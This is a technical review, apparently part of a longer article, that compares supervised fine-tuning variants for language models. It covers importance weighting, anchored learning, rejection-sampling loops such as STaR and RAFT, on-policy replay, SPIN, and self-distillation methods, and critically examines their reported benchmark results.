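expected reward = average of [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] × reward

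For any positive number z, z ≥ 1 + log z. Applying this to the ratio gives

expected reward ≥ average of reward × log π(y) + constant

With rewards of 1 and 0, the right-hand side is the SFT objective on the filtered data, up to constants. SFT therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The two sides of the inequality are equal only when the ratio is 1, so the bound gets looser as the model moves away from the reference policy.

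Their importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) tightens the bound by multiplying each demonstration's loss by q(y)/π_ref(y), where q is a slightly older copy of the model. In their toy example, a player chooses between a left lever that pays out half the time and a right lever that always does. A reference policy pulls each equally often, so its successful pulls contain two rights for every left. SFT copies that ratio and earns 5/6 on average. Once the model has reached this ratio, iw-SFT gives each successful right pull twice the weight of a left one. Fitting the reweighted data makes the ratio 4 to 1, then 8 to 1, and eventually the model always pulls right. The weighted dataset is equivalent to successful samples from the current model, but the weights can become extreme, so Qin and Springenberg smooth or clip them.

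On a language model, they applied the idea only approximately. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces from another model. They could not compute that model's probabilities, so they used the starting model as the reference instead. All the weights therefore start equal, and later the traces whose probability has risen most during training get the most weight. This weighting doesn't correct for the difference between the model that wrote the traces and the model being trained. It also can't compare alternative answers when a prompt has only one.

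iw-SFT scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a maths competition, and 64.1% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 56.7% and 60.6% for a model trained on the same data with ordinary SFT. The AIME test has only 30 questions, so the ten-point lead is three questions. Wu and colleagues later compared iw-SFT with DFT on their five models. DFT led on four of them, by 1.3 to 4.2 points, while iw-SFT led on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 39.6% to DFT's 37.2%. On Llama 3.2 3B, iw-SFT did worse than ordinary SFT.

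### Limiting how far the model moves

A loss can also restrict how far the model's predictions move. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the clipping rule from PPO. It divides each token's current probability by its probability under a recent copy of the model, and stops pushing the token up once this ratio passes a limit. If the limit is 1.2, a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the next copy, and it takes about 22 copies to pass 0.5. Just after each copy, the gradient is the same as in SFT, so surprising tokens keep their full influence, but the model learns them more gradually. The method finished ahead of iw-SFT in the paper's own tests.

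*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) builds on DFT and importance weighting, and ties the reweighted objective to the starting model to prevent drift. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, object to fixed reference points in general, because a constant penalty for moving away from the starting model keeps pulling the model back even after it has made progress. Training then ends in a compromise between the old behavior and the new.

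Their alternative, Anchored Learning, moves the reference point. They first run ordinary SFT and freeze the result. They then return to the starting model and train it in rounds. Each round's target, or anchor, is a blend of the current model's next-token predictions and the frozen SFT model's, usually with equal weight on their logits. The model learns to match the blend on the task's data, and the next round starts from there. If the blend averages probabilities instead, with share α for the SFT model, then

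KL(anchor ‖ current model) ≤ α × KL(SFT model ‖ current model)

so the target of each round is never too far away. A similar bound holds for logits.

Wang, Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on iGSM (synthetic school maths), MedCalc (medical calculations) and IFEval. Each cell gives accuracy on the trained task, then the average of six other tests, four of which measure programming:

| Method | iGSM | MedCalc | IFEval |
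|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.4 / 57.1 | 13.3 / 57.1 | 39.8 / 57.1 |
| SFT | 100.0 / 1.7 | 57.4 / 2.6 | 69.4 / 51.6 |
| SFT, a tenth of the learning rate | 93.0 / 49.6 | 54.4 / 47.8 | 44.9 / 55.4 |
| SFT with a fixed KL penalty | 60.6 / 11.9 | 35.6 / 9.2 | 50.4 / 52.2 |
| SFT without high-perplexity tokens | 59.4 / 50.8 | 14.7 / 47.2 | 58.5 / 53.2 |
| DFT | 52.4 / 32.4 | 14.5 / 44.3 | 57.5 / 54.9 |
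| Anchored Learning | 93.6 / 53.3 | 56.3 / 51.1 | 65.2 / 54.2 |

On two of the tasks, the first SFT run destroyed almost all of the model's other abilities. Anchored Learning preserved far more of them, but most of that improvement needs only a lower learning rate, as Joshi and colleagues also found. Compared with low-rate SFT, Anchored Learning retained 3.7 points more on iGSM and 3.3 more on MedCalc, with slightly better accuracy on the trained task. The advantage was larger on Llama 3.2 3B, where Anchored Learning reached 99.4% on iGSM, compared with 64.8% for low-rate SFT. Wang, Sun and colleagues tried only one lower rate in this comparison, so a better-tuned SFT run might have narrowed that gap.

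Anchored Learning also did better when the Qwen model was trained on all three tasks in turn. At the end, the model still scored 70.0% on iGSM, compared with 33.0% after low-rate SFT. The two methods did about equally well on the other tests. Anchored Learning takes roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much training time and memory as SFT.

The theory doesn't explain why Anchored Learning preserves old abilities, because it bounds how far the model moves in each round but not in total. If the model matched every anchor exactly, the starting model's share of the blend would halve each round, and only 1/32 would remain after the five rounds used here. The model would then be almost a copy of the SFT model, which had lost nearly all of those abilities. The actual model kept most of them, perhaps because it matched the SFT model only on the trained task's text, or because training on a full set of next-token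 probabilities changes the model less than training on a single correct token.

### When the surprising token is the lesson

Suppose a model learned from text written in 2021, when Kazakhstan's capital was called Nur-Sultan. The city became Astana again in 2022. A new demonstration that names the capital as Astana would contain a very improbable token in a context where the model is confident, and so would one with a typing error there. DFT would give either token a tiny weight and IDFT practically none, even though the token that corrects the capital's name is the only one worth learning.

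DFT slows such learning but doesn't prevent it. With only two possible tokens and tiny steps, raising the right one's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 19 times as many steps with DFT as with SFT. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary SFT may still be better for teaching facts.

On MedCalc, SFT raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 13.3% to 57.4%, while DFT raised it only to 14.5%. Leaving out high-perplexity tokens, which also limits what the model learns from improbable tokens, raised it to 14.7%. Llama reached 54.7% with SFT, 14.5% with DFT and 8.5% without the high-perplexity tokens. The task requires medical formulas and scoring rules that a small general model may not have learned, and the tokens that state them are likely to be improbable. Undertraining alone doesn't explain DFT's failure, because training changed the Qwen model enough to lower its average on other tests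 by nearly 13 points.

DFT did much better on IFEval, where it gained 17.7 points and lost only 2.2 elsewhere. An instruction-trained model can already write a list or keep to a length limit, and mainly needs to do so more reliably. Similarly, a maths-trained Qwen model fine-tuned on NuminaMath can already use most of the methods, so many of the tokens it gives low probability in that data are matters of wording. Wu and colleagues found that the tokens DFT left with the lowest probabilities were generally connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas.

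A developer could also keep moderately surprising tokens and discard only extreme ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing all tokens whose centred log-likelihood fell below a cutoff. The table gives average accuracy on six maths benchmarks:

| Tokens removed | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | 52.7 | 55.7 |
| Below −5 | 55.0 | 59.1 |
| Below −10 | 52.8 | 52.5 |

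The middle cutoff worked best for both models. The paper concludes that tokens between −5 and −1 are useful for training and that the most extreme ones are noise. The second conclusion is less secure for the larger model, because more than half of its drop at the loosest cutoff came from a single multiple-choice benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues also say that IDFT approximates the best cutoff automatically, but its formula is much stricter than that cutoff. A token scoring −1 gets a weight below 0.02, and one scoring −2 gets a weight below one millionth. IDFT therefore discards most of the tokens that were useful in their test, and a gentler version of the formula might work better.

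## What if the model writes its own responses as it trains?

A dataset selected or rewritten to fit the starting model fits less well once training has changed that model. Developers can avoid this by running rejection sampling in a loop. In each round, the model writes a batch of responses, SFT trains it on the ones that pass a check, and the updated model writes the next batch.

### STaR and RAFT

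In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this loop to teach reasoning to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter base model. They had thousands of questions with known answers but only about ten worked solutions, which they put in the prompt as examples. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning and an answer. They kept the reasoning that led to right answers, fine-tuned on it, and had the new model attempt all the questions again.

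When the model got a question wrong, they added the right answer to the prompt as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training, an early form of guided rewriting. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt and 60.0% after SFT on bare answers. After training with the loop, it scored 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. A fine-tuned GPT-3 about thirty times as large scored 73.0%.

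STaR is not strictly on-policy, because each round of training restarts from the original GPT-J to avoid overfitting. The model trained on the text is therefore an earlier version of the one that wrote it.

*RAFT* (Reward rAnked FineTuning, 2023), unrelated to the 2026 rewriting method of the same name, continues training from the current model instead. It also replaces the check with a ranking. It samples K responses to each prompt, scores them with a reward model, and trains on the best one. Starting from a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on chat data, RAFT with K = 32 raised the average reward from 0.77 to 2.29, compared with 2.08 for PPO. The comparison somewhat favours RAFT because it trained the whole model, while PPO trained only a small set of added weights due to memory limits.

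### Why filtered SFT is a form of REINFORCE

Write r(y) for the reward of a response y. Reinforcement learning tries to increase the expected reward:

expected reward = Σ π(y) × r(y)

gradient = Σ π(y) × r(y) × ∇ log π(y)

If r is 1 for correct responses and 0 for all others, the wrong responses drop out of the sum. Let p be the model's chance of answering the prompt correctly. Then

gradient = p × [average of ∇ log π(y) over correct responses]

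The average in brackets is the SFT gradient on correct samples. If two of eight samples are correct, REINFORCE adds the gradients of their log-probabilities and divides by eight, while SFT on those two samples divides the same sum by two. Zelikman and colleagues use this argument to describe STaR as an approximate policy gradient. The equivalence is exact only for the first update after each round of sampling.

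The factor p affects how much each prompt counts. Keeping every correct sample preserves REINFORCE's weighting, but keeping only one per prompt gives hard prompts more influence. If the developer draws eight samples per prompt, keeping one correct sample multiplies a prompt's REINFORCE gradient by 1.1 when the model succeeds 90% of the time and by 7.7 when it succeeds 1% of the time.

Filtered SFT ignores wrong answers but still makes them less likely, because raising the probability of correct responses leaves less for wrong ones. Subtracting a baseline from the rewards would penalize wrong answers directly, but on fresh samples it leaves the average gradient unchanged, because ∇ log π(y) averages to zero over everything the model writes. A baseline mainly makes the updates less noisy. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that RAFT, trained only on rewarded samples, was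 competitive with GRPO and PPO. It traced GRPO's main advantage to discarding prompts on which every response is wrong, which a filter for correct answers does automatically.

The noise could still do harm by narrowing what the model writes over many rounds. If all eight responses to a prompt are right, filtered SFT makes those eight more probable at the expense of equally good responses that the model happened not to sample. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), entropy fell most severely in the runs that trained only on tokens with non-negative advantages.

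### Shortening reasoning traces

Thinking models often write far more than a problem needs, and many reinforcement learning methods use elaborate rewards to shorten their traces. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) simplified this approach in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*. They dropped the KL penalty, the baseline and the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, and gave a reward of 1 to correct responses of at most 3,500 tokens and 0 to all others. With these changes, the method amounts to sampling eight responses to each maths question and doing SFT on the ones that are correct and short enough.

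The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks and the average number of tokens per response, for two thinking models distilled from DeepSeek R1. The second row is an earlier method that runs SFT on a fixed set of the model's own concise solutions, and ThinkPrune is reinforcement learning with the same kind of reward:

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.0 / 10,178 | 73.3 / 8,199 |
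| SFT on fixed concise solutions | 55.6 / 7,892 | 71.6 / 8,089 |
| ThinkPrune | 56.8 / 2,806 | 69.7 / 4,188 |
| On-policy SFT | 59.9 / 2,186 | 72.8 / 2,454 |

On-policy SFT cut the length by 70 to 79% with almost no change in accuracy. It also needed only about 30% of ThinkPrune's training time. The task suits the method because both models could already solve most of the problems, so training only had to make their shorter solutions more likely. All five benchmarks test maths, so the results don't show whether the models kept their other abilities.

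To test whether fresh samples were responsible, Zhao and colleagues built a version that generates its training data in advance. Using the same sampling and filter, it generates responses to enough questions for 50 training steps, trains on them for one epoch, and then draws new responses, repeating this process seven times. On the 7B model, this version shortened responses only modestly and lost substantial accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Zhao and colleagues conclude that on-policy data is the main reason the method works.

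The difference is surprisingly large. On-policy SFT used a learning rate of 0.0000001, at which a model should change very little in 50 steps, so the pre-generated text would have stayed close to on-policy. Lanchantin and colleagues had also found that occasional refreshes worked about as well as constant ones, though with DPO. Some other difference between the two versions may have contributed.

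Stable training required a sampling temperature of 1 and the right way of averaging the loss. Lower temperatures made responses too short and reduced accuracy, sometimes until training collapsed. At a temperature of 0.6, a model that gives two continuations probabilities of 60% and 40% samples them in a ratio of 1.97 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1. If it learns to match that ratio exactly and repeats the process, the ratio reaches 184 to 1 after five rounds, even if both continuations are equally good. For the loss, dividing each response's total by its own length gives every token in a 500-token response six times the weight of a token in a 3,000-token one. This made length and accuracy fall to nearly zero after about 250 steps. Dividing by the length of the longest response in the batch prevented the collapse.

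### Learning from earlier checkpoints

Trajectory-Mixed Supervision (TMS), which Khan and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, uses neither a reward nor a check during training. It begins with ordinary SFT on demonstrations and saves ten checkpoints, each of which writes one response to every training prompt. A second run starts from the original model. For each example, it trains on the demonstration with probability 25% and otherwise on a randomly chosen checkpoint's response. Early checkpoints write much like the original model, and late ones have mostly learned the task.

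Demonstrations replace the reward. Llama 3.3 70B generated the demonstrations in these experiments, and Khan and colleagues kept only the correct ones, so they still needed a checker to prepare the data.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on six tasks. The table gives the average score on the trained task, the average drop on the other five, and the score on ARC-Challenge. Final-SFT trains on responses from the finished SFT model:

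| Method | Trained task | Drop on other tasks | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.9 | – | 80.5 |
| SFT | 70.2 | 39.2 | 42.7 |
| Self-SFT | 67.1 | 29.3 | 51.8 |
| Final-SFT | 69.1 | 35.1 | 45.2 |
| GRPO | 70.8 | 1.9 | 80.2 |
| TMS | 70.8 | 2.3 | 79.2 |

TMS appears to match GRPO in both learning and retention. Khan and colleagues credit the mixture for keeping the training text close to the changing model and for including several ways to solve each problem. But one of their ablations is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Performance on other tasks dropped only 2.0 points when they drew responses only from roughly the last third of the checkpoints. Final-SFT trained on text from the end of the same kind of run, which should be quite similar, but its performance on other tasks dropped 35.1 points. The late-checkpoint mixture even included demonstrations, which did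 the most damage when used alone.

The SFT baseline is puzzling too. The TMS paper lists a learning rate of 0.000005 for Llama 3.1 8B and reports an average drop of 32.9 points after SFT. At the same rate and with smaller batches, Joshi and colleagues saw a drop of only 1.6 points after training on IFEval. According to the abstract, TMS also beats iterative SFT, the most natural rival, but the results tables don't include it. Until someone reproduces the result against well-tuned SFT, it is weak evidence that old checkpoints can replace a reward.

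### Rehearsing old tasks

Replay, a common remedy for forgetting, mixes some examples from earlier tasks into the data for the new one. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, keep the old prompts but replace the stored demonstrations with the model's own answers. After each task, the current model answers prompts from all earlier tasks. A scorer ranks the answers, and ordinary SFT then trains the model on the best ones together with the next task's demonstrations.

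Training on a model's own answers can protect old skills even though it teaches nothing new. At first, those answers are probable, so training on them barely changes the weights. As training on the new task changes the model, they become less probable, and the SFT loss on them moves the model back toward its earlier behavior.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues used two scorers. One is the task's own metric, such as accuracy or overlap with a reference summary. The other is the model's average log-probability per token, which needs no reference answers. They tested both on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes classifying financial statements, summarising meetings and completing code. Each task had 5,000 training examples, and a replay budget of 1% allowed 50 of the model's answers in total, divided among the earlier tasks. Each cell gives average accuracy at the end of the sequence, then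 the average change in a task's score after the model had finished training on it:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT without replay | 55.0 / −13.9 | 50.8 / −17.1 |
| Replay of demonstrations, 1% | 62.6 / −4.3 | 58.3 / −5.4 |
| Own answers, task metric, 1% | 65.5 / −2.3 | 61.9 / −2.9 |
| Own answers, log-probability, 1% | 65.1 / −2.1 | 61.5 / −2.7 |
| SDFT-2026 | 61.2 / −1.0 | 57.0 / −1.3 |

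Replaying the model's own answers nearly halved the forgetting that remained with ordinary replay. SDFT-2026, which distils on-policy from a copy of the model, caused even less forgetting but gave lower final accuracy, largely because it scored poorly on summarising meetings. With a 10% budget, the Qwen model still forgot less when it replayed its own answers (−0.7 against −1.4), but replaying demonstrations gave slightly higher final accuracy (66.1 against 65.9).

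Another test at the 10% budget replaced the highest-scoring answers with the lowest-scoring ones from the same model. Forgetting increased, with a score of −3.5, which was worse than with demonstrations. Both sets of answers were on-policy, so this shows the importance of the filter, although the abstract presents it as evidence that on-policy text matters more than quality. The filter also changes which prompts the model rehearses, because high scores go mostly to questions that are easy for the model. Replaying demonstrations for the same prompts would show how much it matters that the model wrote the answers.

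Predictably, the log-probability scorer can select wrong answers for rehearsal when the model assigns them high probability. This happened on one of the two arithmetic tasks, where the Qwen model finished at 59.6% with this scorer, compared with 67.7% with the task metric and 61.6% with no replay.

### Preferring the demonstration to the model's answer

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) also samples from the current model, but it uses those samples as examples of what to avoid. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) have the model answer each prompt in an ordinary SFT dataset. They then train it with a loss much like DPO's, using the demonstration as the chosen response and the model's answer as the rejected one. The improved model writes the rejected responses for the next round. One prompt asks how most commuters in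 Southampton travel. The demonstration includes a caveat about having no current data and suggests buses, while the model's answer gives made-up percentages for car and public transport use.

SPIN needs no reward model or human comparisons. It assumes only that the demonstrations are better than what the model writes. The starting model was a version of Mistral 7B already trained with SFT on about 200,000 chat examples. Using 50,000 of those examples, SPIN raised the model's average score on six public benchmarks from 58.1 to 63.2, whereas further SFT brought no improvement or lowered the scores.

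Chen, Deng and colleagues prove that SPIN reaches its optimum only when the model's distribution matches that of the demonstrations, at which point chosen and rejected responses can no longer be told apart. This is also the optimum for SFT, so SPIN pulls the model towards the outside writer even though half of its training text is on-policy. If the model writes a correct proof with "so" where the demonstration uses "hence", SPIN makes the model's version less probable, whereas a filter for correct answers would have kept it.

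SPIN therefore has no built-in protection against losing earlier abilities. Its loss discourages large departures from the previous round's model, but that reference model is replaced every round, so the total change can keep growing. The benchmark gains don't contradict this, because the starting model had already learned from the same demonstrations and needed to change less. A model that surpasses its demonstrators would also get worse under SPIN, since the loss would still push it toward their answers.

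### Unsolved prompts, missing checkers and compute

A filter for correct answers skips prompts that the model never solves, so STaR without hints trained on only 25% of the GSM8K questions and reached 10.1% accuracy. Hints supplied reasoning for only another 0.5% of the questions. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, eight samples have a 0.8% chance of including a correct answer, and it takes 693 samples for a 50% chance. RAFT ranks responses, so it always has something to train on, but the best of 32 responses may still be bad.

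Repeating the loop can help the model solve some of these prompts. When Zelikman and colleagues taught GPT-J addition without hints, it generally learned sums of a given length only after mastering shorter ones. To progress this way, a model needs some initial skill and problems just beyond its current ability. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, couldn't do it even on arithmetic. Sampling at higher temperatures didn't help, because it produced more right answers from faulty reasoning, and the resulting models were worse.

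That failure reflects the weakness of checking only the final answer. A guess passes 20% of the time on a question with five options, and half the time on a yes-or-no question. Many tasks, such as giving advice or writing an essay, have no answer that a program can check. A reward model can score such responses, but RAFT's agreed with human preferences on only 75% of held-out pairs. Picking the highest-scoring of 32 responses also favours those that the reward model overrates. On-Policy Replay filters meeting summaries by their overlap with a reference summary. This partly measures resemblance to the demonstration, so the filter brings back some of the outside writer's style.

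Sampling also takes compute that SFT on an existing dataset doesn't need. On-policy SFT for shorter reasoning generates up to 28,000 tokens per question and discards every response that is wrong or too long. TMS requires ten responses per prompt and a complete extra training run. For RAFT, raising K from 8 to 32 lengthened training only from about 5 hours to 7, because the runs with more samples needed fewer rounds. The fastest PPO run in the RAFT paper took 8.7 hours. RAFT also generates, scores and trains in separate stages, so it needs only one model in memory at a time, whereas PPO typically needs four.

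## What if a model shown the answer acts as its own teacher?

When a program checks only the final answer, a response of several thousand tokens gets a single score, which doesn't show where a mistake began. A demonstration gives a target for every token, but the model didn't write that text. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response, and a teacher model provides a target at each position by computing its own probabilities for the next token. Several methods from 2026 use the student itself as the teacher, with the answer added to its prompt.

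### On-policy distillation

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues set out the general method in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2024). For a response y that the student has sampled, the loss is

Σ D( teacher's prediction for token t, student's prediction for token t )

Both predictions follow the same text, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, and D can be forward KL, reverse KL or a blend. The student generates this text in every case, so the choice of D affects only how the predictions are compared at each position. The method resembles DAgger, with a model in place of the expert. Scoring takes little compute because the teacher processes the finished response in one pass and doesn't generate any text.

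*On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, uses a simpler version that scores only the token the student picked. The reward for that token is its log-probability under the teacher minus its log-probability under the student. If the student gives a token probability 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −2.30. The average reward over the student's samples is the negative of the reverse KL. In one example, a small Qwen model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The largest penalties fell on tokens that began a wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty because it was predictable from the text before it.

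The post mainly claims that on-policy distillation takes less compute than SFT or reinforcement learning, though it does require a teacher that someone has already trained. Thinking Machines started with Qwen3-8B-Base, which scored 60% on AIME 2024 after SFT on 400,000 prompts. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised that to 70%. They estimate that SFT would need about 2 million prompts to reach the same score, which would take 9 times as much compute as distillation if the responses already exist and 30 times as much if a teacher has to generate them first. They extrapolated this from a trend line, and nobody ran the larger SFT job. The post also quotes figures from the Qwen team's training that don't depend on extrapolation. Starting from a model that scored 55.0%, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, and on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800.

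On-policy distillation can also restore lost abilities. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat responses. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its IFEval score fell from 85% to 79%. Thinking Machines then had the fine-tuned model answer general chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as teacher. IFEval recovered to 83%, and the document score rose to 41%, although this stage used no documents.

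SFT on a model's own text doesn't offer the same protection. When Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered responses, the model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The gradient on such data is zero only on average, so each small batch still moves the weights. On-policy distillation with an identical teacher has a gradient of exactly zero on every token. If the student later drifts, the frozen teacher's predictions pull it back.

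### SDFT-2026

A developer who has demonstrations but no stronger model can't use this method directly. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) makes a teacher from the same model by changing the prompt. The student's prompt contains only the question, and the teacher's adds the demonstration as an example response and an instruction to answer in its own way. SDFT-2024 used a similar prompt to rewrite a dataset once, but in SDFT-2026 the teacher only scores what the student writes.

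With x for the question and c for the demonstration, the loss is the reverse KL

KL( π(·|x) ‖ π(·|x, c) ) = average over the student's responses of log [ π(y|x) / π(y|x, c) ]

and training adjusts only the student's side. In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results with forward KL at each token. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. A frozen teacher gave worse results because it missed what the student had learned, and using the student's latest weights made training unstable.

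They also describe the method as reinforcement learning with a hidden reward. They take the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which reweights the current model by exp(reward/β), and solve it for the reward:

reward = β × [ log π\*(y|x) − log π(y|x) ] + constant

where π\* is the best policy, which nobody knows. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the model with the demonstration in its prompt is close to π\*. Dropping β and the constant then leaves

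r(y) = log π(y|x, c) − log π(y|x)

A response gets a high reward if the demonstration makes it more probable. Suppose the model gives the right number a probability of 0.6 without the demonstration and 0.95 with it, while a wrong number falls from 0.4 to 0.05. The rewards are +0.46 and −2.08. But if the word "hence" in the demonstration raises that word's probability elsewhere in the response from 0.1 to 0.3, "hence" gets a reward of +1.10. The assumption matters because the reward can't separate the demonstration's content from its style.

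For the assumption to hold, the teacher must answer nearly as well as possible and stay about as close to the current model as a correct policy can. Shenfeld and colleagues checked both conditions with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ToolAlpaca, a test of calls to software tools. The model solved 42% of the examples without the demonstration and 100% with it. The prompt contained the right call, so the perfect score is unsurprising, but the researchers also read 50 of the teacher's reasoning traces and found all of them valid. The teacher was 0.68 nats from the starting model, while a model trained by SFT on the demonstrations was 1.26 nats away.

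These figures aren't quite consistent. The lemma in *RL's Razor* implies that a model whose samples are always right must have a KL divergence of at least 0.87 nats from one whose samples are right 42% of the time. But the accuracy scores come from greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, while KL depends on all the probabilities. When sampled, the teacher may sometimes be wrong, or the starting model may be right more than 42% of the time.

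### Does SDFT-2026 beat ordinary fine-tuning?

The table shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training on chemistry questions, tool use or clinical questions. Each cell gives accuracy on the new task, then the average of six older tests. The "recovery" row adds Thinking Machines' repair stage after SFT:

| Method | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
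| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then recovery | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| DFT | 54.8 / 60.2 | 64.2 / 60.8 | 36.2 / 64.0 |
| SDFT-2026 | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

SDFT-2026 learned the most on every task and forgot almost nothing. But the measured gap in retention is probably too large, because Shenfeld and colleagues chose every method's settings by accuracy on the new task alone. When Joshi and colleagues also tuned SFT for retention, the same model came within two points of SDFT-2026's chemistry accuracy and lost little more on a different set of older tests. SDFT-2026's lead of more than seven points over SFT in tool use is harder to attribute to settings.

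The gains also seem to come from more than sharpening. SDFT-2026 kept its lead when the researchers sampled up to 128 answers per question and counted a success if any was right, a test that usually shows when a model has only narrowed its output. When they trained one model on the three tasks in turn, it kept each skill as it learned the next with SDFT-2026, but with SFT each skill declined as soon as training moved on.

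To test whether the student's own text mattered, Shenfeld and colleagues had the teacher write responses to the tool-use prompts in advance. One student trained on these responses with SFT, which is close to SDFT-2024, and another learned the teacher's full next-token probabilities on the same text. Both did better than SFT on the original demonstrations but worse than SDFT-2026. This is a better test of on-policy data than most comparisons with reinforcement learning, because all the students learn from the same demonstrations through the same kind of teacher. However, the teacher in SDFT-2026 improves along with the student, and students did worse with a frozen teacher, even when they trained on-policy, so part of the gap may come from the better teacher.

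The comparison on new facts is less even, because SFT trained only on questions and answers, while the teacher in SDFT-2026 also had the source article in its prompt. Shenfeld and colleagues collected Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model could not have read, and generated questions and answers from them. A language model judged the results, and "strict" accuracy required every detail to be right. SDFT-2026 scored 89% and SFT 80%. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%. When the teacher had only the article, strict accuracy fell to 75%. When it had only the answer, and so the same information as SFT, accuracy was lower still. The method's advantage here is that it can use a source document, which SFT on question–answer pairs does not use.

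The model also has to be good at learning from its prompt. In chemistry, SDFT-2026 scored below SFT on a model with 3 billion parameters, but 4 points above it at 7 billion and 7 points above it at 14 billion. SDFT-2026 takes about 2.5 times the compute of SFT and 4 times the wall-clock time, because the student has to write a response to every prompt. The student can also pick up odd habits, such as opening with "Based on the text" when there is no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly prevents this. Shenfeld and colleagues had little success using the method to turn a model that doesn't reason at length into one that does.

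### OPSD and the worked solution

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, developed a parallel method for mathematics called On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD). The teacher has frozen weights and is given a full reference solution in its prompt. Qwen3 models can run with thinking on or off, and the best combination was a student with thinking off and a teacher with it on. The two differed far more on stylistic words than on mathematical tokens, so Zhao and colleagues capped how much any one vocabulary entry could add to the loss.

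The evaluation used three competition benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025), with the trained models' thinking on. With the best checkpoint for each benchmark, OPSD beat GRPO by 5.7 points on the 1.7-billion-parameter model and by less than a point on the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. OPSD also used far less text, with one 1,024-token response per problem compared with GRPO's eight responses of up to 16,000 tokens each.

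The reference solution seems to have had little to do with it. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment with the solution removed, or replaced by the solution to a different problem. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average on the same competitions, first with thinking on and then with it off. Before training, the scores were 63.1 and 19.3:

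| In the teacher's prompt | Thinking teacher | Non-thinking teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The right solution | 65.0 / 33.1 | 64.6 / 19.5 |
| No solution | 65.3 / 44.6 | 64.5 / 20.4 |
| Another problem's solution | 65.1 / 33.2 | 64.9 / 19.1 |

Scores with thinking off rose sharply only when the teacher had thinking on, and they rose most when that teacher was not shown a solution. The students had learned to think even with thinking off. Many of their responses contained the marker that closes a thinking block, though no block was open. Ordinary SFT on the dataset's solutions raised the score with thinking off to 50.0, higher than any of these OPSD runs.

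### SDPO and feedback from a program

Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), gives the teacher feedback on the student's attempt. It puts a program's error message into the teacher's prompt, along with a successful attempt at the same problem if the student has produced one. In a simple example, the model wrote a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." With that feedback in its prompt, the same model gave low probability only to the few tokens that caused the mistake. GRPO would have given every token in the function the same weight.

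SDPO reached 48.8% on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated responses. But Hübotter and colleagues tested the models on the same problems used in training, holding back only half of each problem's test cases. When Adhinarta and colleagues trained three models on one set of the problems and tested them on the rest, GRPO raised accuracy by 2.6 to 4.9 points, while SDPO lowered it by 0.5 to 9.9 points.

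SDPO also caused a lot of forgetting in their experiments. Training Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions with SDPO raised its chemistry score to 77.7%, compared with 68.9% with GRPO. But its average score on biology, physics, materials science and tool use fell by 16.6 points with SDPO, while it rose by 1.6 with GRPO. The student generated all the training text under both methods. Evidently, on-policy text doesn't protect old abilities by itself, and the teacher's targets for that text can damage them.

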